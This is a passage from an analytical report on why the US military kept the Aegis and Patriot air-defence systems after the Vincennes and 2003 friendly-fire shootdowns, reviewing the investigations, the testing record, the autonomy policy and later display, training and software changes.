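Crowe's argument also stopped applying fairly soon. He had defended the deployment only for as long as the Silkworm was a likely threat, and the cease-fire between Iran and Iraq took effect on 20 August 1988, the day after Defense Secretary Carlucci approved the investigation. His reasoning therefore can't explain why the Navy went on building Aegis ships for decades.

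### The Stark and the barracks at Dhahran

Crowe listed the attack on the Stark among several incidents in the Gulf, including mine strikes and Iranian attacks on American ships. The Stark attack probably mattered more than the others, because 37 sailors died when the ship failed to defend itself. The rules that followed gave commanders what Crowe called an "unambiguous responsibility" to protect their ships and people. He judged Captain Rogers by that standard and concluded that Rogers had no other responsible choice, given what Rogers believed.

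The attack on the Stark is a reasonable argument for a system that reacts faster, since the frigate didn't have Aegis and responded too late. But it doesn't show how often a ship with Aegis would fire at the wrong aircraft, and a captain who had the Stark in mind was more likely to make that mistake.

The Army had also kept Patriot after a similar, earlier failure. In *Machine Failing*, Ding describes how an Iraqi Scud killed 28 soldiers in an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in the last days of the 1991 war. Patriot did not intercept the Scud because a timing error in its software had grown while the system ran continuously for a long period. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they did not prioritize it because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

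Those 28 deaths help explain why three deaths in 2003 did not turn the Army against the system. If the nine Iraqi missiles that Patriot engaged that year would together have killed more than three people, Patriot saved more lives than it took. A single hit on a barracks could have killed many more. But the Defense Science Board wrote only that the nine had threatened areas Patriot was assigned to defend, so some might have landed in empty desert and killed nobody.

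Commanders could also keep the Patriot batteries in place and limit when they fired, as they did in April 2003. This comparison leaves out that option, because the only alternative it includes is having no Patriot at all. The case for keeping a weapon is therefore much stronger than the case for letting it fire automatically when many friendly aircraft are nearby.

The benefits and risks are harder to weigh for Aegis. The Vincennes killed 290 people, and a cruiser in the Gulf was useful mainly as protection against an attack that might never come. It protected American sailors, while much of the risk fell on passengers on foreign airliners, who had no say in its use. In 2003 the people at risk from Patriot were allied aircrew, whose own commanders were able to restrict it within days.

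### How good Patriot's record was

The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence in the invasion of Iraq "a substantial success". Colonel Charles Anderson, chief of staff of the Army command that ran it, was more emphatic. He wrote that critics' concerns about Patriot's lethality should be "forever silenced", according to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*.

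Nine successes in nine engagements is a good result, but the sample is small. If the engagements are independent, a system with a 72% chance of stopping each missile would still stop nine in a row about 5% of the time (0.72⁹ ≈ 0.05).

The targets were also easier than the Scuds of 1991. The Defense Science Board noted that they were relatively slow and did not break up in flight. But their short range left crews less time. According to the Arms Control Association, crews had roughly 90 seconds to detect and engage a FROG-7 rocket.

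The perfect score also does not cover everything Iraq fired. The Army report counted another 14 missiles that Patriot did not engage. Four were out of range and one exploded shortly after launch. The report gave no official explanation for the other nine, though it implied that at least three were not heading for anything that needed protection. Patriot shot down no cruise missiles, which fly low and can look like aircraft on radar.

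The Defense Science Board's verdict is fair if it applies only to ballistic missiles aimed at defended areas. Those were also the missiles the Army most needed Patriot to stop. But the record is poor evidence for using Patriot more widely. Hawley wrote in 2007 that the Army also expected to use it against aircraft, cruise missiles and drones, which are much easier than ballistic missiles to confuse with friendly aircraft.

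The Army also needed Patriot outside Iraq. In 2003 the United States was in a standoff with North Korea, and the roughly 37,000 American troops in South Korea had Patriot batteries. The Army report called for its lessons about electronic interference to be applied there too. Retiring Patriot after it shot down the F/A-18 would have left those troops without their main defence against ballistic missiles.

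### The successor that the Army never bought

The Defense Science Board expected MEADS to replace Patriot. The Pentagon had combined the two programmes and planned to add MEADS software and equipment to Patriot units in stages, finishing in about 2015. A MEADS battery would have three radars covering every direction and would exchange data easily with other air-defence systems. That would have reduced the isolation that contributed to the Tornado's loss.

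The board thought the change from Patriot to MEADS would be difficult, partly because several European companies were developing major components. It recommended what it called a conservative course, in which the Army would keep Patriot strong while engineers developed and proved each part of MEADS. It wrote that Patriot would be the main American air and missile defence "well into the future".

In February 2011 the Pentagon announced that it would pay its share of the remaining development costs of MEADS, alongside Germany and Italy, but would not buy the system. The programme had fallen too far behind schedule and become too expensive. The Army kept upgrading Patriot and never made the move to MEADS that the board had expected by about 2015.

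The lack of a replacement was a sound reason to keep Patriot in 2003, but the same reason can be used to keep an old system indefinitely. Upgrades to an old system compete for money with its successor, and each upgrade makes the successor less urgent. To make the argument honestly, its supporters needed to set a date for reconsidering it. The board's date was about 2015, and Patriot was still in service after that.

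A new system would not necessarily have fixed what went wrong. The board wrote that two of the main shortfalls, in identifying friendly aircraft and in sharing a picture of the airspace, were not limited to Patriot. A MEADS battery that interrogated a Tornado with a dead transponder would have got no reply, although its crew might have learned what the aircraft was through the system's better links. The known IFF faults were therefore a strong reason to repair Mode IV and restrict Patriot's fire, but a weaker one to replace the system.

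### The Navy's dependence on Aegis

The Navy had a more lasting reason to keep Aegis than the Silkworm threat. Time called the system the defensive backbone of 14 carrier battle groups, and quoted an unnamed congressional aide who said that those groups "can't survive" if Aegis didn't work, and concluded that the Navy "has to protect the Aegis". The Navy also planned 29 destroyers of a new class, the DDG-51, with Aegis as their air defence, and construction of the first had begun in 1985.

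Auditors had questioned for years whether the Navy knew how well Aegis worked. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed Aegis and Patriot before the Navy and Army deployed them. It warned that both would reach the forces without fully demonstrating their abilities in realistic combat conditions, and blamed a shortage of target drones and equipment that could imitate enemy radars and jammers. GAO's *Status of the CG-47 Cruiser and DDG-51 Destroyer Shipbuilding Programs* (1983) added that the Navy had commissioned its first Aegis cruiser before adequately completing the system's operational tests.

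The fullest criticism, GAO's *Weapons Testing* (1988), came out 23 days after the shootdown. It examined the evidence behind the decision to build the new destroyers. The Navy had tested the destroyers' version of Aegis on land in Moorestown, New Jersey, in 1986. The test system had one radar array instead of four, ran on pre-production computers and could not fire missiles. Live firing at sea would not be possible until 1990. The admiral running the Pentagon's test office in 1983 had rejected a draft of this plan as too unrealistic and asked for live missile engagements before any major production decision. GAO found no such engagements in any later plan.

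The Navy argued that its cruisers' performance at sea had confirmed their results in land tests at Moorestown, so the destroyers' results would be confirmed too. The cruisers carried an earlier version of the radar. GAO compared the cruiser results itself and found that the land tests had not predicted how often the ships would hit their targets at sea.

The sea tests also had problems. In September 1983 the cruiser Ticonderoga interrupted a test because its radar was malfunctioning, returned to port for outside help and then resumed. In an April 1984 test, unusual atmospheric ducting helped the ship track two low-flying targets, but the Navy's report did not mention it. GAO concluded that the evidence did not support the high level of effectiveness that the Pentagon's test office had described to Congress.

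GAO objected that the crews had too much warning of each test attack. The Navy's testers answered that this was irrelevant because Aegis could operate without human intervention. About three weeks after GAO's report appeared, Crowe cleared Aegis partly on the ground that identifying an aircraft was a matter for human judgement. Neither argument required the Navy to find out how well the crew and the computer worked together, which is what mattered in the shootdown on 3 July.

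Even so, GAO's findings made a poor case for withdrawing Aegis, and the agency did not propose it. GAO had shown that the Navy didn't know how Aegis would perform in a hard fight, not that it would perform badly. It also found significant testing problems in all six weapons it reviewed, not just Aegis. GAO's public account of the Aegis tests is about detecting, tracking and hitting attackers, so a cruiser could have passed every test the auditors wanted and still have mistaken an airliner for a fighter.

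### Did money keep the systems in service?

The Aegis tests suggest that the Navy would have kept buying the system whatever the results. In *Weapons Testing*, Chelimsky (1988), head of the GAO division that carried out the review, told a House panel in September that she had found no evidence that the Pentagon's independent test office influenced the full-production decision, except by in effect supporting it. She cautioned that her evidence about the office's influence was inconclusive because it did much of its work informally and left few documents.

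Hawley told Ding that one of Patriot's first control panels was so sensitive that an insect could change the settings by landing on it. But the Army had "already spent all this money on it, and so they fielded it", he said. Ding also cites a GAO finding that the Army thought it necessary to go ahead with production even though tests had found major problems. He argues that large contractors use their close ties with politicians and defence officials to protect programmes like these.

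All of this shows how money and momentum can carry a weapon into service despite its faults. It is weaker evidence about why the military kept Aegis and Patriot after the shootdowns, because by then it depended on both systems and would have kept them even if officials had cared nothing for the contracts. To show that money determined the decision, one would need a case in which officials rejected a workable alternative to protect the programme. In 1988 the Navy had no other ship as good at stopping a mass missile attack, and in 2003 MEADS was still in development. Past spending contributed to this lack of alternatives, since money spent on Aegis and Patriot had not gone into developing them.

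### Who took the blame

Crowe's finding that Aegis "performed as designed" helped the Navy. He also found no culpable conduct on the Vincennes and wrote that Iran bore the principal responsibility, because it had started the gunfight and then let an airliner fly into it. His account gave the United States no reason to withdraw Aegis or punish anyone.

On 5 August 1988, General Crist issued a letter of censure to the captain's air-warfare adviser for failing to make sure that what he told Rogers was accurate. The letter was non-punitive, meaning it was private, stayed out of the officer's record and was intended to help him improve. Crowe recommended withdrawing it. He didn't think the adviser's mistakes amounted to culpability, and he argued that the letter could no longer serve its private purpose with so much public attention. Carlucci agreed and ordered its withdrawal on 19 August.

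Crowe's point about publicity was reasonable, but the outcome looks odd compared with the forced retirement of the Stark's captain. After the Vincennes shot down an airliner, even a private letter of criticism was dropped. Other captains could easily have concluded that firing too late would hurt their careers more than firing too soon.

"Performed as designed" is also a narrow standard. Ding points out that military investigators often count software as having failed only if it doesn't meet its written requirements. By that standard, a display that meets its specification but misleads its users hasn't failed. In the same part of his endorsement, Crowe did recommend improving the displays, but he did not count them among the causes.

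Ding suggests that this pattern arises because boards of inquiry usually consist of military operators, who would prefer not to implicate the senior officials responsible for buying the equipment. That may explain why Fogarty didn't ask who had designed the displays. It is a less convincing explanation of why the Navy kept Aegis, because the Army kept Patriot even after its reviewers had openly blamed the software.

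The Army's board of inquiry wanted to reprimand the tactical director in the F/A-18 case, but it also blamed the Army's training. Hawley, who put more of the blame on the system's designers, recommended rethinking the automation and developing more expert crews. He did not recommend retiring Patriot. Where the blame fell therefore seems to have affected who had to change after each shootdown much more than whether the system stayed in service.

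### Systems that officials did stop

The American government sometimes abandons systems like these. In August 1985 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled the Sergeant York, an Army anti-aircraft gun, after he concluded from tests that it wasn't worth the cost. In 1994 the Federal Aviation Administration cancelled or cut back much of its Advanced Automation System, which IBM had been building since 1988 to replace air traffic controllers' computers and displays.

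Rising costs and years of delay did more than safety doubts to stop the air traffic control system, but safety did play a part. The agency wanted the most critical functions to be available 99.99999% of the time, which allows about three seconds of failure a year, and software that reliable is very hard to write and test.

| System | Stage when officials decided | What could do the job in the meantime | Decision |
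|---|---|---|---|
| Sergeant York | Early production | The Army's older air-defence weapons | Cancelled |
| Advanced Automation System | Development | The controllers' existing computers | Largely cancelled |
| Aegis | In service, with more ships on order | Ships with slower air defences | Kept |
| Patriot | In service in several countries | Nothing comparable until about 2015 | Kept |

The biggest difference was that the cancelled systems had not yet replaced the older ones. When the aviation agency gave up on its new system, controllers kept using the old one, and the result was more delay and a lot of wasted money. Withdrawing a Patriot battery from Kuwait in March 2003 would have immediately exposed the troops it was protecting.

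Air traffic controllers also face no enemy, so if their equipment becomes unreliable, they can space aircraft farther apart or keep them on the ground until it is safe to continue. An air-defence crew can't delay an attack in the same way. Ding cautions for a similar reason that lessons from air traffic control may not carry over to combat, where safety competes with effectiveness. Still, the comparison suggests that doubts about a system have the most effect before people depend on it, which for Aegis and Patriot was when GAO was warning about the tests.

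### The exemption for defences against sudden attack

The Pentagon later included the case for systems like Aegis and Patriot in its general policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter issued the directive in November 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced the original on 25 January 2023.

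The directive requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the services field them. It exempts certain defensive weapons that choose and attack targets while an operator supervises them and can step in. These weapons may defend crewed ships, vehicles and aircraft, or fixed sites with people in them, against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. They may target only objects, such as incoming missiles, not people. The exemption covers only the senior review, so the services must still test the weapons and train their operators.

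An Aegis ship defending itself in Auto-Special closely fits this description. A Patriot battery protecting an air base also fits, but one that moves forward with ground troops, as some did in Iraq, is harder to describe as defending a fixed site. The exemption does not cover the shootdown of Flight 655, because the crew chose the target and fired the missiles manually.

The exemption rests on the same reasoning as Patriot's automatic mode. But it is based on the weapon's purpose, and a weapon built to stop missiles will also fire at anything its software misidentifies as a missile, as the loss of the F/A-18 showed. The safety of treating missile defence as a special case therefore depends on how reliably the software recognises missiles.

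The wording may already be changing. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and told him to review it every year after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending on 24 July, so the 2023 text is the latest confirmed version.

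A week after the memorandum, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a hurried revision. He asked how the Pentagon would protect American and allied personnel if the new rules sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force.

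## What the Navy changed after 1988

Aegis stayed in service, so the safety of airliners over the Persian Gulf depended on what the Navy changed around it. Rear Admiral Fogarty ended his report of 28 July 1988 with a list of proposals. General Crist rejected two on 5 August and approved the rest. Admiral Crowe added his own requests on 18 August, and Defense Secretary Carlucci sent the file to the Secretary of the Navy for action the next day.

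What these officials proposed is much better documented than what the Navy did about it. No public follow-up report has come to light listing which of the proposed changes reached the ships. For several of them, the best evidence is a passing remark in a later research paper.

| Proposal | Decision in August 1988 | Public evidence of what followed |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude on the large screens | Approved for study | None that the Navy installed it |
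| A sign that an aircraft is climbing or descending | Crowe asked for it | Conventional systems still lacked it in 1996 |
| An IFF range gate that follows the selected track | Approved for study | None |
| A reworded radio warning | Crist rejected it | The Gulf command had issued its own new wording |
| A 25,000-foot notice to Iran | Crist rejected it | He left the subject to international aviation channels |
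| New airline routes over the Gulf | Approved | None in the investigation file |
| Exercises with simulated airliners | Approved | Computer simulations, but no record of live exercises |
| A study of stress in combat | Approved and extended | A research programme that lasted through the 1990s |

### Altitude on the large screens

Fogarty asked the Navy to reconsider the design of the large screens so that officers could choose to show altitude on them. Crowe also wanted the screens to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. After visiting a mock-up of Aegis at Wallops Island with Carlucci for a partial reconstruction of the shootdown, Crowe thought a captain needed a way to separate crucial information from the rest and see it without looking back and forth between displays. He recommended more "human engineering", meaning design based on how people read and use equipment.

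Carlucci told reporters that the Navy would modify the displays, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The best evidence of what followed that stated plan comes from a Navy-sponsored research project. In *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) describe an experimental display with an arrow showing whether an aircraft's altitude is rising, steady or falling. They call the arrow a unique feature and write that officers using conventional systems had to infer the trend.

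The indicator of climb or descent that Crowe had asked for, and that an RCA engineer had wanted in the 1970s, was still not standard in 1996. The Navy may have met Fogarty's smaller request for an altitude figure by then, since a screen can show altitude without showing whether it is rising or falling. The figure alone would have contradicted what the crew was telling Captain Rogers on 3 July 1988.

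### The IFF gate and the checks before firing

Fogarty also asked the Navy to investigate whether the IFF console's range gate could follow the selected track automatically, instead of staying over the airport as it had on the Vincennes. A moving gate would have excluded replies from the airport once the airliner was far enough away, but it couldn't have separated them from the airliner's replies just after take-off.

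He also proposed a quicker remedy, a notice to all Aegis ships explaining the advantages and drawbacks of the console's settings. He asked the Navy to find out why two of the ship's internal voice circuits worked badly under heavy use. No public record shows that the Navy carried out any of these three proposals.

Some of Crowe's suggestions needed no new equipment. He wanted crews working near airliners to follow a formal process for designating targets and to keep better discipline on the voice circuits. He also wrote that one of the two senior air-defence officers should confirm important reports, such as a descent, especially when they arrive just before the captain fires. On the Vincennes, the captain's adviser could have done this by reading a figure already in front of him. This check was probably the most useful change anyone proposed, relative to the effort it required. Crowe addressed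 it to the Vincennes and its chain of command, and no public record shows whether it became a rule on other ships.

### Reaching the pilot

Fogarty thought the standard radio warnings were ambiguous because a pilot couldn't tell which aircraft they were for. The Vincennes had mostly described Flight 655 by its course, speed and altitude. But a pilot's instruments show airspeed, which can differ a good deal from the ground speed that a ship's radar measures. Fogarty proposed a warning that began with the aircraft's Mode III code, which the pilot had set himself, and gave the aircraft's position relative to a landmark. Crist rejected it because he considered the Gulf command's own revised warning adequate. His endorsement does not reproduce that warning, so it is hard to judge whether he was right.

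Better-worded warnings would have helped only if the pilot was listening. According to Fogarty's chronology, the frigate Sides broadcast a warning on the civilian distress frequency at 06:53, about a minute before the launch. The warning included the airliner's correct code, 6760, but nobody answered, which fits Fogarty's view that the pilot was not monitoring that frequency.

The surest way to reach the pilot was through the air traffic controllers he was already talking to. Cox counts seven warnings on the military distress frequency and three on the civilian one, but none on air traffic control frequencies. Fogarty knew that ships carried too few VHF radios to monitor the civilian distress frequency and talk to controllers at the same time, but he didn't recommend adding more. He asked only that the Gulf command keep working with air traffic control agencies and American embassies to solve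 the problems of identifying and contacting airliners.

One of those problems was that ships lacked current schedules, routes and transponder codes for commercial flights. More than 1,000 of these flights crossed the region each week, or about six an hour. Fogarty wanted each ship arriving in the Gulf to get a fuller briefing on airline traffic. A briefing could teach a crew the routes, but to know that a particular flight was running late, the crew needed reports from the airport as aircraft took off. No public record shows whether the Navy arranged for these reports.

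### The 25,000-foot proposals

Fogarty wanted the United States to notify Iran that American forces would presume an aircraft crossing the Gulf coast harmless only if it flew above 25,000 feet. Helicopters and small aircraft that couldn't fly that high would have to radio their intentions at least five miles from any American unit. Crist rejected the notice because the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel, was already handling the appropriate parts of it.

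He did not object to the altitude, and he approved without comment a separate proposal that included it. Under that proposal, the United States would ask ICAO to redraw the airline routes over the Gulf. In the meantime, a notice would direct all flights to reach 25,000 feet over land before crossing the water, and to begin their descent over land.

This rule would have been hard for short flights to follow. At the rate Flight 655 climbed, an airliner needs about 83 nautical miles to reach 25,000 feet. Bandar Abbas is on the coast, so aircraft leaving for Dubai would have had to circle or fly inland first. The rule would have helped ships' crews, because an aircraft that high is unlikely to be attacking, but it would also have made any airliner that climbed normally look more suspicious.

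The United States had already issued a notice in September 1987 telling pilots in the Gulf to monitor the distress frequencies and be ready to identify themselves to warships. Crowe complained that few airlines had changed their routes in response, and Cox writes that nobody knows whether the pilot of Flight 655 received the notice. A second notice would have had the same weakness unless controllers enforced it. The investigation file ends in August 1988 and does not include ICAO's decision.

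### Why the rules of engagement stayed the same

Fogarty recommended no change to the rules of engagement, and neither Crist nor Crowe asked for one. All three agreed that the existing rules had permitted Rogers to fire, so preventing another mistake would depend on giving the next captain better information.

There was a reasonable case for this. The rules dated from the attack on the Stark, and a captain who had to be certain before firing might lose his ship. Fogarty wrote that seeing an aircraft was the only sure way to tell an airliner from an attacker, and the United States did not have enough fighters in the region to keep some always available to check. A rule requiring visual identification would often have left ships unable to defend themselves.

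This approach was weak because it could not work until crews had better information. Fogarty considered altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft meant no harm, but for at least eight more years the Navy left crews to work out for themselves whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Until the displays and procedures improved, another captain given the same false reports could have fired under the same rules.

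### The research programme on stress

The clearest result came from Fogarty's request for a study of stress, which led the Navy to set up a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Fogarty had asked the Navy to examine how stress affects crews on ships with complex electronic systems, and to consider a psychological profile for the people who work there. Crist added that battle simulations should include the effects of overload on the human players. Carlucci announced that Aegis operators would undergo psychological testing, but there is no public record that the Navy introduced it.

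Joan Johnston, a psychologist the Navy hired to work on the programme, said on The Human Behavior Podcast's *Why High Functioning Teams Fail with Dr Joan Johnston* that a congressional investigation led to a directive to fund six years of research. Both accounts of the programme's origin are probably right, since Fogarty had raised the subject and Congress could press for the money. Johnston knows the programme's history at first hand, but her memory of the shootdown is less reliable. She says other ships told the Vincennes that the aircraft was an airliner, when the captain of the Sides kept his assessment to himself.

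The programme had an advisory board with a chairman from 1988, and Johnston says its research began in about 1990. Riffenburgh (1991), in *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Program Study*, names the two Navy laboratories that ran it. The one in San Diego developed displays, and the one in Orlando developed training. The programme was planned to last six years, but experiments were still going on in 1999. The main public papers on TADMUS do not give its budget.

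Collyer's *The 27th International Applied Military Psychology Symposium* (1992) includes an early plan by Janis Cannon-Bowers and Eduardo Salas, who designed the training research. They interviewed and watched Navy crews, then chose forms of stress they could produce safely and repeatedly. They would create time pressure by making a possible attacker first appear closer to the ship, and uncertainty by withholding information such as an IFF reply. They would also play several relevant voice messages at once, add irrelevant talk in the background, and keep people working until they tired.

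The overlapping voices were realistic. Johnston recalls that operators at sea wore headsets that carried different conversations in each ear, and that she could bear to listen for only five or ten minutes. Fear of dying was the one important stress on the Vincennes that no laboratory could reproduce.

For the experiments, the San Diego laboratory converted a simulator the Navy had used to train crews to hunt submarines. Hutchins and Duffy (1992), in *Decision Making Evaluation Facility for Tactical Teams*, describe six networked personal computers that imitated the main air-defence positions on an Aegis cruiser, including the captain, the anti-air warfare coordinator, the identification supervisor and the tactical information coordinator. The people in these four positions had all played a part in the shootdown. The computers recorded each participant's actions, and experimenters played the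 people outside the room, such as foreign pilots and the battle group's commander.

Morrison and colleagues report that in early tests, teams of experienced officers confused track numbers and misremembered whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Some connected past events with the wrong track, or kept to their first judgement of a threat whatever they learned later. They don't state how often this happened, but their findings suggest that other good crews could make the kinds of errors made on the Vincennes. This supports the case for changing the displays as well as retraining one ship's crew.

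### How the experimental display worked

The San Diego researchers wanted to show officers the ship's existing data in a form they could use at once. They chose not to have the computer make decisions or filter out much information. An earlier study, based on interviews and observation, had found that officers assessed a situation mostly by matching it to something they had seen before. This accounted for 87% of the relevant exchanges of information. In another 12%, the officers built an explanation for events that didn't fit. The display had parts to support each kind of thinking.

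To aid quick recognition, the display plotted an aircraft's altitude against its distance from the ship and replayed its path. It also showed the ranges of the aircraft's likely weapons and of the ship's own missiles. A summary beside the plot gave the current figures, and a timeline listed the actions that the ship's orders called for as the aircraft came closer.

For harder cases, another panel listed the evidence for and against the current assessment, what evidence was missing, and what an officer had to assume to accept the assessment. For Flight 655, the altitude plot would have shown a rising line. The panel could have listed the civil transponder code and the steady climb as evidence against the F-14 label, but it would also have listed the unanswered warnings and the military airfield as evidence for it.

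This would have been little use to a captain who had selected a speedboat instead of the aircraft, as Rogers had. A later version of the display addressed the problem with a row of small read-outs for the most urgent tracks, each with its own altitude arrow. They stayed on screen whatever the officer had selected.

### What the display experiment found

Eight experienced Navy teams tested an early version of the display. Each team worked through four simulated peacekeeping missions near a coast, with many ambiguous contacts and little time. In two of the missions the captain and the tactical action officer had the new display beside their usual ones, and in the other two they had only the usual ones. The researchers varied the order so that practice wouldn't favour either condition. Morrison and colleagues report these results:

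| Measure | With the new display |
|---|---|
| Critical contacts identified early and midway through a mission | More |
| Critical contacts identified late in a mission | About the same |
| Timely defensive actions against imminent threats | More |
| Warnings sent and radars pointed at contacts | No difference |
| Spoken exchanges of sensor data | Fewer |

The differences in the first, third and last rows were statistically significant. Officers looked at the new display in 66% of the moments that observers sampled, and rated its usefulness at 5.97 out of 7. They particularly liked the altitude plot and the evidence panel, and rated the panel highly for helping them avoid attacks on friendly or neutral aircraft.

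That rating is the closest the experiment came to the problem of 3 July. The paper reports no count of shots at airliners or other harmless aircraft, with or without the display. Faster defensive action against real threats is valuable, but it doesn't show that a crew would be less likely to fire at the wrong target. If the Vincennes crew had acted sooner on the same mistaken belief, they would have shot the airliner down sooner. The better recognition of important contacts is more encouraging, because a captain who notices an aircraft earlier has more time to identify it.

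The sample was also small. For the drop in spoken exchanges, the paper gives a test statistic of 2.16 with 15 degrees of freedom, which implies 16 pairs of observations from eight teams. The analysis therefore counted each team twice, although two results from the same people are not fully independent. Even with that generous count, the statistic barely passes the usual significance threshold of 2.13. The researchers didn't have the resources to measure each part of the display separately, so the experiment can't show how much the altitude plot or any other single feature contributed.

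The scoring of defensive actions is also open to doubt. Experts scored them using a modified index of team performance. Three years later, Johnston, Paris and Smith wrote in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* that getting raters to agree on a version of this index had been a major challenge. They had to redesign it and retrain the raters.

### Training teams to correct themselves

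The Orlando laboratory's methods covered making decisions, working as a team and controlling stress. *Toward Development of a Tactical Decision Making Under Stress Integrated Trainer*, by McCarthy, Johnston and Paris, gives an example of a stress lesson. A student plays an officer who needs an aircraft's altitude from another ship and discovers that the data link is down. In one version he shouts at his colleagues, and the team stops working while it waits for direction. In the other he relaxes his neck muscles, tells himself he can handle the problem and asks what happened. He learns that the link's frequency has changed and restores the link.

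Teaching everything would have taken about 12½ hours. For the programme's final experiment, Johnston and colleagues cut it to about five and a half:

1. Students spent two and a half hours on computer lessons about making decisions with incomplete information.
2. In a half-hour workshop, they learned to recognise good and bad teamwork, such as passing information on time and correcting one another's errors.
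3. They then fought two simulated battles together over two and a half hours. After the first, an instructor led a review in which the team identified its own mistakes. After the second, the student acting as captain led the review.

During the reviews, the team could replay the battle on the experimental display and pause it at difficult moments. For example, the exercise's rules told crews not to warn an approaching aircraft until it had left its own country's airspace, but because of the Gulf's geography, it might already be close enough to fire by then. Inexperienced students often handled this badly, and the replay let them plan what to do the next time.

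The shorter course had no separate lessons on managing stress because the researchers had to fit the training into the time available at the Navy's school, and they gave priority to decisions and teamwork. That may have been sensible, but the programme was founded to study stress, and the course it ended up testing was mostly about other skills.

Both papers report that the training methods improved performance in earlier experiments, but neither gives the size of the gains. The final experiment was to compare eight six-person teams that had the display and the training with eight that had neither. The participants were all students at the Surface Warfare Officers School in Rhode Island, and each team would face four half-hour battles set in the Persian Gulf.

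By June 1999, four teams in each group had finished. Another five teams had tried the display without the training in 1998, bringing the total to 78 people. Johnston and colleagues had no results to report yet. Their design could show whether the display and training together helped, but it was less suited to showing why. The trained teams took part for two days and the others for one, so extra practice and attention could explain part of any difference. The five display-only teams would provide only a partial check.

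### What reached the fleet

The best evidence that TADMUS changed ordinary Navy training is that, by the late 1990s, the school was using the TADMUS simulator to prepare officers for posts at sea. The students in the final experiment had all spent at least 48 hours on it beforehand, and the untrained group's sessions followed the usual simulator training in the school's six-month course. This partly meets Fogarty's request for training amid civilian traffic, if the ordinary lessons resembled the experiment's crowded Gulf battles.

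He had also asked for live missile exercises in which some target drones would fly like airliners, with the right transponder codes, close to other drones that played attackers. Using real equipment, including the IFF console that misled the Vincennes crew, crews would have had to decide which drones to shoot at. He also wanted the whole fleet to use a common guide for identifying aircraft in such conditions. No public record shows that the Navy held these exercises or issued the guide.

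The evidence that the fleet used the team training is weaker. In 1998 McCarthy and colleagues were developing a computer course for schools and ships, but their paper describes only plans. By 1999 another Navy research programme had adapted the teamwork workshop to help instructors aboard ships. The workshop came closer to reaching working crews than any other part of the course, though Johnston and colleagues do not state how many ships used it.

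No public record shows that the Navy installed the experimental display on its cruisers. Parts of it went to another research project, which was developing a console that would let a smaller team run a ship's air defence. A smaller team would pass fewer reports by voice, which is how the false report of a descent spread on the Vincennes. But it would also have fewer people to notice a mistake, and on the Vincennes only one officer in a crowded room suggested that the aircraft might be an airliner.

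## What the Army changed after 2003

After 1988 the Navy worked mainly on what a ship's officers could see and how they talked to one another. The Army had a further problem after 2003, because Patriot's software had produced false labels that its crews believed. Over the next 15 years the Army changed the software, the command arrangements, the IFF equipment and, to a lesser extent, the training.

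More is publicly known about the Army's changes than the Navy's. The Pentagon's testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), reported regularly on Patriot, and Hawley watched the work from inside the Army. Much of the technical detail is still classified, so it is easier to learn which faults the Army was trying to fix than how it fixed them.

### New software

The Army updates Patriot's software, and sometimes its hardware, in large releases called Post-Deployment Builds, or PDBs. In its report for 2004, DOT&E wrote that the war had revealed significant problems with Patriot and that the programme office was addressing them through the system's continuing development.

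The PDB-6 release incorporated lessons from the war. Hawley describes it as addressing many of the faults generally blamed for the shootdowns. DefenceTalk's *Full Range and Capability of Affordable Patriot Weapons System Demonstrated* describes it as a mix of lessons from Iraq, user requests and improvements the Army had already planned.

Neither account lists the individual fixes, but a later flight test suggests that the Army had changed how Patriot recognises anti-radiation missiles, after the software mistook the Tornado for one. In December 2007 the Army launched two targets that imitated these missiles to test improvements to Patriot's classification software. Both targets failed soon after launch, according to DOT&E's *Patriot / Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program* (2008), so the test didn't show whether the improvements worked.

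The British inquiry had wanted tighter criteria for that label, but no public source confirms that the Army tightened them. Tighter criteria mislabel fewer aircraft but also miss more real missiles, so the Army needed to test with both realistic missile targets and friendly aircraft to find out whether the balance was right.

The next release, PDB-6.5, contained fewer changes than the Army had expected in 2004, according to DOT&E's *Patriot/MEADS* (2010). PDB-7, which soldiers tested from May 2012 to January 2013, came with a new operator station. Defense Daily reported that it replaced the old cathode-ray tubes with 30-inch displays. The Defense Science Board had asked for better screens, among other changes, but soldiers did not test them until nine years after the war.

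PDB-8 dealt most directly with the problems of 2003. According to DOT&E's *Patriot* (2016), its aims were to counter newer threats, identify aircraft better, reduce false tracks, protect the radar from electronic interference and make fuller use of a new interceptor. Soldiers ran the main operational test from September 2016 to November 2017. In *PAC-3* (2017), DOT&E expected the Army to decide in 2018 whether to field the release.

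Fourteen years after false missiles appeared on Patriot screens in Iraq, the Army was still working on false tracks. PDB-6 may have fixed only some of their causes, or new transmitters may have created new ones. Safety was only part of the reason for the upgrade. The U.S. Army's *Patriot force halfway thru major modernization* presents PDB-8, which converted the radar from analogue to digital processing, mainly as a way to use the new interceptor's full range. The safety fixes were probably easier to fund as part of a release that also extended the weapon's reach.

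### A larger team to decide when to fire

The Army also tried out a change in command during the operational test of PDB-6, in 2006 and early 2007. In 2003, two people in a battery's control van had handled each engagement, under a battalion command post. For the test, the Army added a Fire Coordination Center to that command post. Hawley, whose laboratory evaluated the soldiers' side of the test, compares the center to the combat information center on an Aegis cruiser. If the idea worked, the center's team would become the "trigger-puller" for Patriot. Hawley thought the Army was implicitly accepting, by trying this, that two people in a van were "no longer viable".

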